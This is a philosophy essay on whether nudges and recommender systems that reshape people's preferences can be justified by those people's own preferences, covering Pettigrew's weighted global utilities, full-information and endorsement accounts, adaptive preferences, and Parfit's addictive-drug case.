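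Harman doubts that the rule catches every mistake. An action might be best for a person in every way she should care about, even though she will wish she hadn't done it if she does it, and will be glad she didn't if she doesn't. Her preference against the action would not depend on what she does, so that preference would satisfy the rule and still mislead her. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist, so this is not yet much of an objection.

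Harman treats being glad as evidence that a choice was best, and she assumes that waiting to have a child would be better for the girl whatever the girl later prefers. Someone who thinks preferences are evidence of welfare can agree, but someone who thinks welfare *consists* in satisfied preferences can't simply adopt her conclusion. On that view, as Harman acknowledges, the satisfaction the girl will get is itself a reason to have the child.

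### Asking at both times

The obvious fix is to nudge a person only if she would agree to it both before and after. People might resist a nudge if warned about it, but Pettigrew notes that this does not matter, because the designer only has to work out what they would say. The woman in Happy Parent would have refused beforehand, so the nudge towards adoption fails this test.

The repair also settles the two-feed example, because the viewer would have refused the clips beforehand, while documentaries suit both his starting preferences and those he would have after a year of watching them. But even a starting preference of 5.1 to 4.9 for documentaries would have ruled out the clips, however much he would have come to love them.

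Pettigrew rejects the repair because it can also approve a nudge that seems bad for the person. In the case he calls Unhappy Parent, a man greatly values both the life of a parent and a life without children, and he slightly prefers to be a parent. If he adopts, he will come to value his life very little, but he will think that a life without the child would have been even worse. Pettigrew gives these numbers for the two cases:

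| Case and time | Value of life without children | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Anyone who does not adopt keeps their earlier values. The unhappy parent would assent to the nudge to adopt both beforehand, when he values adopting at 128 and not adopting at 120, and afterwards, when he values them at 12 and 8. Yet Pettigrew thinks he would be better off without children, with a slight regret, than as a parent who values his life so little.

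He reaches this verdict by comparing the 12 the man would give his life as a parent with the 120 he would otherwise have given his life without children. The rankings do not justify that comparison, for the reason Broome gave about comfort and excitement. If we multiply the man's values after adopting by 20, they become 160 and 240. He still ranks the two lives in the same order, but parenthood now looks twice as good as the alternative. The example is convincing mainly because we picture someone exhausted and miserable. Those feelings are a good reason to think he is badly off, but his ranking of the two lives does not reveal them.

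### Preferring the life one doesn't have

In *Prudence for changing selves*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006) starts from the reverse of the viewer's case. Suppose you are thinking of getting married, and you know that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. A test that uses only the preferences you hold afterwards rejects both a nudge to marry and a nudge to stay single, because either one, if it succeeds, harms you by those preferences. By the same test, neither feed can harm the viewer.

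Bykvist answers that what is prudent depends only on how you feel about a life while you are leading it. He therefore ignores the married man's envy of single life and the single man's envy of marriage, and compares how the married man feels about being married with how the single man feels about being single. For the unhappy parent, he would compare 12 with 120 and favour a life without children. For the viewer, he would compare 9 with 8 and favour the clips. Bykvist removes the preferences that made the marriage case a paradox, but his comparison still needs a common scale.

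In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that views about welfare may become incoherent if preferences determine what is *better* for us while desires determine what is *good* for us. The marriage example can show how. Suppose that when married, you want to be married but want even more to be single, and when single, you want not to be single. If we judge each life by what you want while leading it, marriage is good for you and single life is bad for you. But by the preference you have when married, single life is better for you. So something bad for you would be better for you than something good, which is incoherent.

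### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew thinks that asking at both times is right, but that the person should answer for her whole life. When she makes a decision, he argues, her present self chooses on behalf of all the selves that make up her life, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. She should therefore average how those selves value each possible life, giving each self some weight. Pettigrew calls the values of a self at one time its *local* utilities and the average her *global* utilities. The designer should ask whether her global utilities favour the nudge both before and after it.

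Pettigrew thinks a person making a decision must give each of her past, present and future selves some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. He thinks she may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will affect heavily. Within these limits she can choose the weights, for example by giving little to a future self in whom she hardly recognises herself.

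Suppose that before the decision each would-be parent gives three quarters of the weight to the present self and one quarter to the future self. For the unhappy parent, adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Remaining childless scores 120, because his values then never change. The nudge fails, as Pettigrew wanted. For the happy parent, adoption scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and remaining childless scores 12. If she also gives more weight to her present self after adopting, adoption scores higher then too, so the nudge passes.

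Surprisingly, the new test approves the same nudge that seemed to refute the old one. Pettigrew accepts this result, because the nudge serves her ends once she counts her future self's values. But the result hardly depends on the weights he chose. With these numbers, adoption wins unless she gives her present self about 97 percent of the weight. A strong enough preference after the nudge can outweigh almost any preference before it.

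The same method gives an answer for the two feeds. Let *w* be the weight on the viewer's starting preferences, which leaves 1 − *w* for his resulting ones. The scores are

clips: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

documentaries: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

Clips win only when 9 − 5*w* is greater than 8 − 2*w*, which means when *w* is below one third.

| Weight on starting preferences (*w*) | Clips | Documentaries |
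|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ¾ | 5.25 | 6.5 |
| ½ | 6.5 | 7 |
| ⅓ | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| ¼ | 7.75 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 8 |

At *w* = 1 we judge only by what the man wanted at the start, and at *w* = 0 we get Bykvist's comparison of 9 with 8.

Pettigrew's test requires approval at both times, and the weights may change in between. Suppose that before the year begins the man sets *w* at ¾, because he identifies most with himself as he is. Clips then fail the test. After a year of documentaries he again identifies most with his present self, so he sets *w* at ¼. If he uses that weight for both possible years, clips win by 7.75 to 7.5, and the nudge towards documentaries fails as well, even though he now prefers documentaries by 8 to 3. He can avoid this result by giving less weight to the clip lover he might have become, because he can't recognise himself in that man. Pettigrew allows such reasons,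 but then the answer depends heavily on which self sets the weights.

Pettigrew anticipates a similar objection, that he introduced global utilities because local ones change, but the global ones change too. He replies that someone who chooses on behalf of other people must consider their interests, but need not consider how they would have balanced everyone's interests if they were choosing. This seems fair when a single self makes a single decision, but less convincing for a test that consults two selves and gives either of them a veto.

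The threshold of one third also depends on putting all the numbers on one scale. If we double the clip lover's values to 4 and 18, clips win whenever *w* is below five sixths. If we double the documentary lover's values instead, documentaries win at every weight. Pettigrew's weights do not determine which scale to use.

### Who sets the weight

In Pettigrew's account, the viewer sets the weight *w* himself, and a designer who wants to nudge him has to find out that weight. She can listen to how he talks about his future and look at his past choices. If he says he would not recognise himself as a clip lover, he probably gives that self little weight. Pettigrew points out that governments already need this kind of knowledge for ordinary nudges. Whether they may nudge a worker to raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 depends on how much he cares about himself in retirement.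 If the worker and the official both know the arguments and still disagree about whether it is rational to care so little, Pettigrew thinks the official should go by the worker's view.

Many people have never set such weights, and few viewers will have thought about *w* before turning on the television. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person, if she considered the matter, would choose weights that favour it both before and after the nudge. He rejects nudges towards ends that she would not have chosen, because he thinks a government that may shape its citizens' ends has too much power. He compares such nudges to party propaganda in schools, and suggests that the objection may extend to anyone with very significant power over a person's life. He does not rely on the objection that these nudges violate autonomy, which he thinks fails on a common liberal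 view. That view requires only that a person endorse her ends when she reflects on them and on how she came by them, and the nudged parent does endorse hers.

In the chapter at The Victorian Web, Ten calls approval that an intervener has produced in this way "manufactured consent". He also does not make later consent a condition of weak paternalism. If the man whom a bystander seizes at the unsafe bridge later condemns the rescue, it would be wrong to seize him again, but the first rescue was still justified if nobody could have known that he would object. Under Thaler and Sunstein's test, by contrast, later approval is enough, so manufactured consent can satisfy it.

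Asking the person before the nudge as well as after it should help, since the nudge can't have produced her earlier answer. But Pettigrew's average weakens this protection, because her earlier answer now includes the satisfaction that her altered self will feel. If the video service could make the viewer value clips at 100 instead of 9, he would have to put about 98 percent of the weight on his starting preferences to keep documentaries ahead. The more the service could change his preferences, the stronger its case for doing so would be, even by his own earlier judgement.

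Ten's safeguard for children was Rawls's original position, in which people choose without knowing their own values, and we can apply it to *w*. People in that position still know general psychology, so they would know that feeds can shape tastes. Here, the viewer would not know whether he will be the man before the year or the man after it. If he treats the two as equally likely, he sets *w* at ½, and documentaries win by 7 to 6.5. If he instead protects whichever self does worse, as Rawls thought people in this position would protect the worst-off members of society, he compares the 4 that the starting self gives clips with the 6 that it gives documentaries, and documentaries win again. But the two approaches disagree if the clip lover's values are doubled, since equal weights then favour clips by 11 to 7, while protecting the worse-off self still favours documentaries.

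## Correcting preferences by information, endorsement or history

Pettigrew's average counts nearly every preference the viewer will ever have, whatever produced it. Many philosophers have instead proposed judging a person's welfare only by the preferences that he would have if fully informed, that he wants to have, or that arose in an acceptable way. If one of these conditions ruled out either the clip lover's taste or the documentary lover's, we could judge the two feeds by the remaining taste.

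### What a fully informed person would want

Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows in his behaviour from his true preferences, which are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises, rewards or pressures him. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and considered a desire rational if it would survive the procedure or result from it. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, while other writers require full information.

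Brandt's procedure deals with some of the desires that worried Hart. Suppose a boy's parents always spoke of manual trades with contempt, and as a man he can't bear the thought of being a carpenter, though he would enjoy the work. Brandt would call this aversion artificial, because experience of carpentry could not have produced it. If the man keeps reminding himself where he got the aversion and what a carpenter's day is like, it should fade. But Brandt concedes that a desire acquired early enough may resist any amount of this treatment, in which case it is rational by his definition.

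In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a person, A, being advised by A+, a version of A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that A+ would want A to pursue, supposing A+ were in A's place. The test uses what A+ wants for A, rather than for himself, because their needs can differ. For example, A+ has no use for further information, since he already has it all, but he may well want A to get some.

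Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed counterpart, knows this, and knows that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon help with both the illness and the homesickness. He would therefore want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, however unappealing Lonnie finds them. Loeb (1995) says that when a person's desire changes as he learns more, the later desire seems to reflect progress, and the fuller information seems to be responsible.

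Lonnie wants to feel better throughout but, like Mill's man at the bridge, is mistaken about the means. An interest in something for its own sake is harder to correct with facts, and Zhuang (2025) concentrates on such intrinsic interests in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. The two-feed example is of this kind, since the clip lover and the documentary lover may both be fully informed.

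Railton could try to do better by consulting the viewer's informed self before the year begins, since that adviser would know what it is like to live through both years. But how the adviser gains this knowledge can affect what he wants.

### How the informing changes the answer

The philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in many ways. The viewer could learn about his year of watching clips from a chart of his hours, from film of himself laughing on the sofa, or from a novelist's account of his evenings. All three could be accurate and vivid, yet each could leave him with different desires. We cannot tell which to use from Brandt's requirement that the facts be "ideally" vivid.

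Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because a person can learn some things about a life only by living it, as in Paul's transformative experiences. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper that the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the two ways an ideal judge might acquire such experience. He might live the lives one after another and remember each, or forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end.

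A judge who remembers earlier lives can't experience later ones as the people who lead them do. In Sobel's example, someone who has already lived a dozen modern lives can no longer find out what it is like to be Amish and to have known nothing else. The order of the lives matters too. The two men who each spent a year with both feeds got the same information in a different order, and each came to prefer the feed he had watched first. An idealised preference formed this way is itself endogenous, because it is produced by the procedure that was supposed to correct for such influences.

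Forgetting avoids that problem, but when the judge recovers his memories, he remembers loving clips and being bored by documentaries, and he also remembers the reverse. Each memory comes with its own verdict, and he has to weigh them. *Against utilitarianism* lists the possible reply that some algorithm could combine the verdicts, but nobody has specified it. Pettigrew's weights would be one candidate, but they have the difficulties of scale discussed above.

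The first of Rosati's (1995) two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review, is that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants. To understand fully how a blunt woman's remarks hurt her friends, the adviser has to feel for those friends. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order what an imaginary chocolate-loving self would choose. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that this adviser's preferences may not.

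Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, so one person can compare the two. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character from which to prefer either.

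Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories requiring a person to know everything about her options. A theory that required only what she is capable of knowing might avoid them. Murphy also suggests that a more modest condition could avoid Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Loeb points out that a person's good would then depend implausibly on the science of her day. The modest condition also doesn't help with the two feeds, because both versions of the viewer could meet it.

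Railton partly recognises the difficulty. He admits in a footnote that informing a person may alter the interests we want to measure, and that merely asking people about their preferences can do the same. He treats this as a problem of measurement. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, which stay the same even if Lonnie-Plus's psychology goes wrong in the idealising. That is a good answer for dehydration, but in the viewer's case the relevant facts are his tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones, both of which Railton includes among the facts that determine a person's interests. At the start of the year, the man has the capacity to become either a clip lover or a documentary lover, and it is hard to see how having both capacities could favour one outcome over the other.

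*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why anyone should idealise preferences at all. We check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and a fresh battery would be no improvement. Similarly, information improves a preference that serves as evidence of some independent good. Someone who believes preferences constitute welfare needs another reason to trust the informed ones.

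Gwern replies that Sobel wrongly requires an ideal judge who never errs. He argues that this demand would rule out almost any moral theory, and that we can accept a judge who sometimes errs. But if a person's welfare simply is what the ideal judge prefers for him, the judge cannot be wrong about it. Only someone who treats preferences as evidence of welfare can accept a fallible judge. A defender of this constitutive view might say instead that most people would rather act on informed preferences than on mistaken ones. That is plausible, but then informed preferences count because people endorse them.

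### Wanting to have the desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made endorsement central to his account of free will. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as another cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stop, and he wants the desire to stop to be the one he acts on. When he gives in, Frankfurt describes him as a passive bystander to his own behaviour. If we adapt this idea to welfare, which Frankfurt wasn't writing about, a preference counts towards a person's welfare only if, on reflection, the person wants to have it and to act on it. In this sense, a person's ultimate preferences are the ones they endorse.

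The endorsement condition works well for a viewer who is still watching clips at one in the morning and wishes he were asleep. It also applies to Voorhoeve's gourmand, who would rather have a taste for music. His love of food is real and well informed, but he doesn't endorse it.

The endorsement test fails with the clip lover, who is delighted with his taste. A year of watching clips can change what a man thinks of both clips and the people who love them. At the start, he wanted to be the sort of man who watches documentaries; now he finds that sort of man somewhat priggish. If we doubt his second-order attitude because the feed shaped it, we could ask whether he endorses *that* attitude too, but the feed may also have shaped his answer. Frankfurt thought a person could stop the regress by identifying decisively with one of his desires. He also held that it doesn't matter what caused the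 identification, so he would have accepted the clip lover's enthusiasm as it stood.

Gerald Dworkin did think the cause mattered. In work from the 1970s, he required that a person identify with his desires and that this identification have what he called procedural independence, which it lacks if it results from manipulation or deception, for example. Dworkin knew that he then had to distinguish influences that subvert a person's powers of reflection, such as hypnosis, from those that improve them, such as a good education. Hart did not draw this distinction when he wrote of "artificially" stimulated desires, but Dworkin needed it for attitudes about desires.

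### Recommenders and the authentic self

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's distinction to recommender systems and argues that they both help and hinder authenticity. He takes authenticity to involve both acting on desires that one reflectively endorses (volitional alignment) and knowing which desires those are (self-understanding). In his example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but would really like to paint lacks alignment as long as she stays, and also lacks self-understanding until she works out why she is miserable.

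Brown thinks social media feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rank items mainly by users' behaviour. In a simplified ranking formula that he reproduces, a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times as much. The formula also rewards the time a user is likely to spend on an item. Suppose someone spends twelve seconds on a video. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, or found it eye-catching but think such videos are a waste of time. Or his wife may have been talking to him, and he wasn't looking at the screen. The system records twelve seconds in every case, and will probably show him more videos like it.

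As evidence of misalignment, Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no reward for doing so, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to. It doesn't bear on people who have come to want what they are shown, because they would have had no reason to set a limit.

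People can also learn about themselves from recommendations. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind from algorithms, because algorithms generalise from groups and because it is up to each person to decide what she wants. Brown answers that this objection applies only to someone who defers to the system without thinking. House used the recommendations to raise a question and answered it herself.

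Brown worries that people may misread their recommendations. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. Brown therefore wants systems to explain what "users like you" means. He also wants users to have more control, though he recognises that too much could prevent discoveries like House's, since she was unlikely to ask for sapphic music. He suggests, for example, a survey question that mentions the group whose tastes the user seems to share and asks if she would like more of what they watch.

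An accurate explanation would have saved Farah from her mistake, but it would not show whether a desire existed before the recommendations or grew out of them. House describes recognising something about herself, and we have little reason to doubt her. But if a service told our viewer that people like him love clips, he might start to think of himself as a clip person and become one. Brown accepts that people construct some of their second-order desires, and that the lawyer may have formed her wish to paint only after a colleague asked whether she had always expected to practise law. He thinks people construct such desires well when they understand what suits them and will help them flourish. That is sensible, but it means judging endorsed desires by an idea of flourishing that doesn't come from the endorsement itself.

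### How the desire arose

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) begins from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. His preference is adaptive, meaning that it adjusted to the options he had, and Elster thinks we should not use it to justify those options.

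Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires. Suppose a runner injures her knee, knows that she will never race again, and sets about learning to love swimming. She too has adjusted to her options, but knowingly and for a reason, whereas the fox's preference changed without his noticing. Elster also notes that character planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people like the fox run down what they can't, so we would be suspicious of a runner who insisted that running had always been stupid.

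According to Elster, a want cannot be the product of necessity if the person is free both to do the thing and not to do it. Most of the viewer's preferences would meet this condition, including his love of clips. He could have searched for a documentary on any evening, but his taste for clips grew because the service recommended nothing else. Elster's distinction between planning a change in one's preferences and making the best of a deprivation is also hard to apply here, because the viewer did neither.

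John Christman's condition covers more kinds of influence. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asks whether a person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention to the process. Her acceptance must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have inhibited her reflection. In later work, he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history.

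Christman's condition can disqualify desires that the person endorses now. *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021) describes a method, taken from the writer Nir Eyal, for keeping people engaged. A notification draws the user in, and the hope of a reward gets him to respond. Unpredictable rewards keep him coming back, and the app then gets him to invest something that makes him likely to stay. Suppose a man is content with his fondness for an app until he learns that its makers built it this way, and then he is appalled. His fondness counted until that moment by Frankfurt's condition, but it never counted by Christman's, because he would have resisted if he had seen what was happening.

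But a person may approve of the process by standards that the process gave her. Rubel and colleagues imagine someone brought up in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict information and assign strict roles to men and women. As an adult, she has the means to leave but doesn't want to. If she reflects on her upbringing, she may well be grateful for it. Christman can reply that the leaders inhibited her reflection. Rubel and colleagues also require an adequate range of options and social support. They warn, though, that their invented case doesn't entitle anyone to dismiss the values of real people. To apply their requirement, we have to decide which options are adequate, and we can't base that decision on the preferences in doubt.

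A test based on history can also discount preferences that should count. A woman whose father locked her in a room to practise the piano may condemn what he did and still love playing. Christman's 1991 account implies that she is not autonomous with respect to this love, because she resisted its development at every stage. That may be right about autonomy, but it would be strange to conclude that playing does her no good.

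Suppose the service told our viewer truthfully what it was doing and why. Looking back on the year, the clip lover thinks the service introduced him to something wonderful. The documentary lover he might have become would have thought the same. Neither rejects how his taste arose, so both tastes would satisfy Christman's condition.

### Preferences that adjust to deprivation

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum think that adaptive preferences discredit any attempt to measure welfare by what people want or how satisfied they feel. Sen argues that people who have been poor or oppressed for long enough learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want no more than they can get. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen didn't infer that the widows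 were healthier. The survey measured perceived health rather than preferences, but it offers a similar lesson, that people with low expectations complain less.

Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. A critic could point out that the programme shaped their attitudes just as much as deprivation had. Nussbaum can answer that clean water is good for people whether or not they have learned to demand it, because she bases her judgement on a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health. This answer is convincing about water, but it judges welfare by the list rather than by what people prefer.

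Several philosophers have replied that adaptation is a poor reason for discounting a preference. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. People constantly adjust their ambitions to their talents and incomes, and someone who never did so would be miserable. Bruckner accepts only those adaptive preferences that the person endorses on reflection, a test that returns to Frankfurt's condition and has the same difficulties.

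Serene Khader, writing about women's empowerment in poor countries, keeps the category but narrows it. She calls a preference *inappropriately* adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and would be expected to change in better conditions. She stresses that such people are often making reasonable trade-offs. A wife who eats last may be keeping the peace with relatives she depends on, without thinking that she deserves less food, so outsiders should ask her before they draw conclusions. Khader's condition relies on a conception of flourishing, though a minimal one, and it does not help us choose between two ways of spending an evening that are both compatible with a decent life.

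Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. He thinks that if such a preference is a bad guide to someone's good, something other than its being adaptive must explain why, and that preferences that never adapted to anything can have the same defect. This seems right about the runner and the fox, who both adapted. We still have to find the defect, and we have looked for one in the clip lover's information, his endorsement and the history of his taste.

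Elizabeth Barnes shows how the idea of adaptive preferences can be misused. Many disabled people say that their disability doesn't make their lives worse, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes replies that the same reasoning would let us dismiss gay people, or women in a sexist society, who say they are content with who they are. We would need an independent reason to think the condition is bad. If we take that reason from the intuitions of people who aren't disabled, we are only preferring one group's testimony to another's, since non-disabled people have adapted to their bodies too.

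Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. Once a transformative experience has given someone a preference, getting what she prefers may be better for her, as she now is, than the alternative, even if a different change would have been better for her earlier self. In the two-feed example, taking the clips away from the clip lover would now make his evenings worse, but turning him into a clip lover may have been a mistake.

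These verdicts are consistent because one compares clips with documentaries for a man whose taste is settled, while the other compares two changes he might have undergone. Terlazzo thus explains why it can be wrong to reverse a change that it was also wrong to cause. But to show that the year of clips was a mistake, we would need a way to compare the man it produced with the man he would otherwise have become, and preferences alone have not provided one.

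### Whether there are true preferences to find

These methods all assume that the viewer has a true preference to uncover, but he may not have one. Thaler and Sunstein themselves wrote in 2003 that "in many domains, people lack clear, stable, or well ordered preferences", and the evidence for this is quite strong. In some well-known experiments, people choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet, but when asked to price each bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. They know the odds and the prizes in both cases, so more information would not reveal which bet they really prefer.

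Even if such reversals affect only trivial choices, and people have stable preferences about the things that matter to them, those preferences may be too imprecise to correct particular choices. A man may value health, pleasure and friendship all his life. To correct his choice of dinner by appeal to these values, we need to know how much health he would give up for how much pleasure, and he has probably never settled that. It is not irrational for him to choose between a pudding and an apple, usually getting some of each good, and to work out what he cares about as he goes along.

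If that is how people are, an idealised preference has no definite starting point. Before we can work out what the viewer would want if he were better informed and more careful, we have to describe what he wants now, and that description will depend on how we ask him. Each description could lead to a different idealised preference, even before we choose the order in which to inform him. In that case, there would be no fact about his true preference for us to discover.

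In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, one reader argues that a good account of welfare should leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness should not draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs. Many other pairs are easy to rank. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that contains petrol. The man will not want the petrol, no matter how we question him or in what order we inform him. Similarly, the viewer would rather watch either clips or documentaries than a year of test cards, and he would say so both before and after the year, whichever feed he had. But he may have no true preference between clips and documentaries that is independent of the feed.

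## Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

Unlike the viewer's two tastes, which compete for the same evenings, a new desire need not compete with anything. Suppose Joan has never cared for puzzles. A friend gets her to want a crossword with her breakfast, and then brings her one every morning. All her earlier preferences are as well satisfied as before. The question is whether she is now better off, because she wants something and gets it, or only as well off as when she didn't want it. Galbraith's complaint about producers who create the wants they satisfy raises the same question on a larger scale.

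The political philosopher Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that someone who judges welfare by desires could favour satisfying the desires people have but be "neutral about making satisfied desires". On this view, Joan's friend does her good by bringing the crossword once she wants it, but not by getting her to want it. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, contrasts this with the standard view that a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains, and finds both views attractive. It seems kind to introduce a friend to a dish she will come to love, and someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. But satisfying people by changing what they want to match what they will get can look like cheating.

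### Parfit's addictive drug

The best-known case against counting new satisfied desires toward welfare comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines telling someone that he is about to make her life go better, and then injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake each morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives her enough of the drug to satisfy it every morning. The injections are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her life goes on as before.

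She would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards she always regrets it. But her regret is mild, because she suffers only from the thought of being addicted and the nuisance of carrying supplies. What Parfit calls a Summative theory adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, weighting each by its strength, so it implies that the drug is good for her. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and her wish to be rid of the addiction has a strength of 2, she gains 8 a day, or 2,920 a year. Parfit finds this implausible, as most readers probably do.

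Parfit rejects the obvious repair of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have, which is close to the endorsement condition adapted from Frankfurt. The repair would imply that agony can't be bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony intensely desires not to be in that state, but she would prefer not to have that desire, because if she didn't mind the state, it wouldn't hurt. This argument relies on Parfit's view that a sensation is painful only because the person dislikes it, so someone who thinks pain is a distinctive feeling could resist the argument.

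Parfit's solution is to count only *global* preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the first injection, the addict prefers a life without the addiction, so the drug makes her life worse. Her desire for the drug each morning does not count separately, because she already took those mornings into account when she formed her preference about the addiction.

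Parfit supports this with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. Each day of the endless life brings a few small desires and satisfies them, so its total satisfaction must eventually exceed that of the fifty years. He thinks the fifty years would still be better for him, and expects he would prefer them whichever life he led.

### Heathwood's defence of adding up

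The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends the additive view against both examples. He doubts that the drug case is possible as Parfit describes it. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it, and goes on wanting it while it happens, yet supposedly feels no pleasure. Parfit says elsewhere in the appendix that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so by his account the injections should be pleasant. If they are, the drug is hard to distinguish from a harmless morning coffee that someone loves and can always get. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" is misleading here, since psychologists use it only for habits that cause distress or harm.

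The addict wishes she weren't addicted, but Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing left her averse to innocent pleasures. It would be best for that person to lose the aversion. If she can't, she may as well enjoy the pleasures and put up with a little guilt.

This is a good reply to Parfit, but it works by putting pleasure back into the example. Christoph Fehige, in a case Dietz quotes, asks whether we do Kate a favour if we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give her a pill that makes her want it to be red. If Kate never hears about the paint, she gets what she wants without enjoying it. Many desire theorists would ignore her wish because it isn't about her own life, but we can change the example so that it is. If the pill makes her want to live in a street with an even number of lamp posts, and she does live in one but never counts them, it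 is hard to see how the pill has helped her.

Heathwood also finds the idea of a global preference unclear. Even a youthful hope of becoming a philosopher, which seems as broad as desires get, isn't about one's whole life. If preferences about parts of a life count too, the addict can consider this morning's injection "as a whole" just as she can her addiction.

Heathwood responds to the example of the endless life by asking us to imagine doubling the fifty years while making each year 95 percent as good. Almost anyone would choose the longer life. If we keep doubling it on the same terms, after 59 doublings each year is less than 5 percent as good as it was at the start. Someone who prefers every longer life to the one before it, but also prefers the original fifty years to the last, has inconsistent global preferences. Parfit might refuse one of the doublings, but Heathwood's argument still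 shows that a preference about whole lives can need correction as much as a craving can.

### When the drug also changes the global preference

Parfit's solution depends on the addict's lasting regret. Suppose the drug also makes her proud of her habit. She now pities people who wake up with nothing to look forward to, and when she considers her life as a whole, she prefers it with the drug. Before the injection, her global preference was against the addiction. The drug has now produced a global preference in favour of it, just as it produced the cravings.

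Parfit discusses a similar conflict in a milder case. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would never regret either choice. If we judged only by the preferences he ends up with, whichever he chose would count as better. He therefore compares how strong his preference would be in each alternative. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play gives him the better evening.

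The same comparison favours the improved drug, because the woman is fiercely glad to be an addict with it and would be only mildly glad not to be one without it. A manufacturer could make the injection beneficial by this standard just by making her prouder of being an addict. The comparison also faces Broome's difficulty about putting both sets of preferences on one scale.

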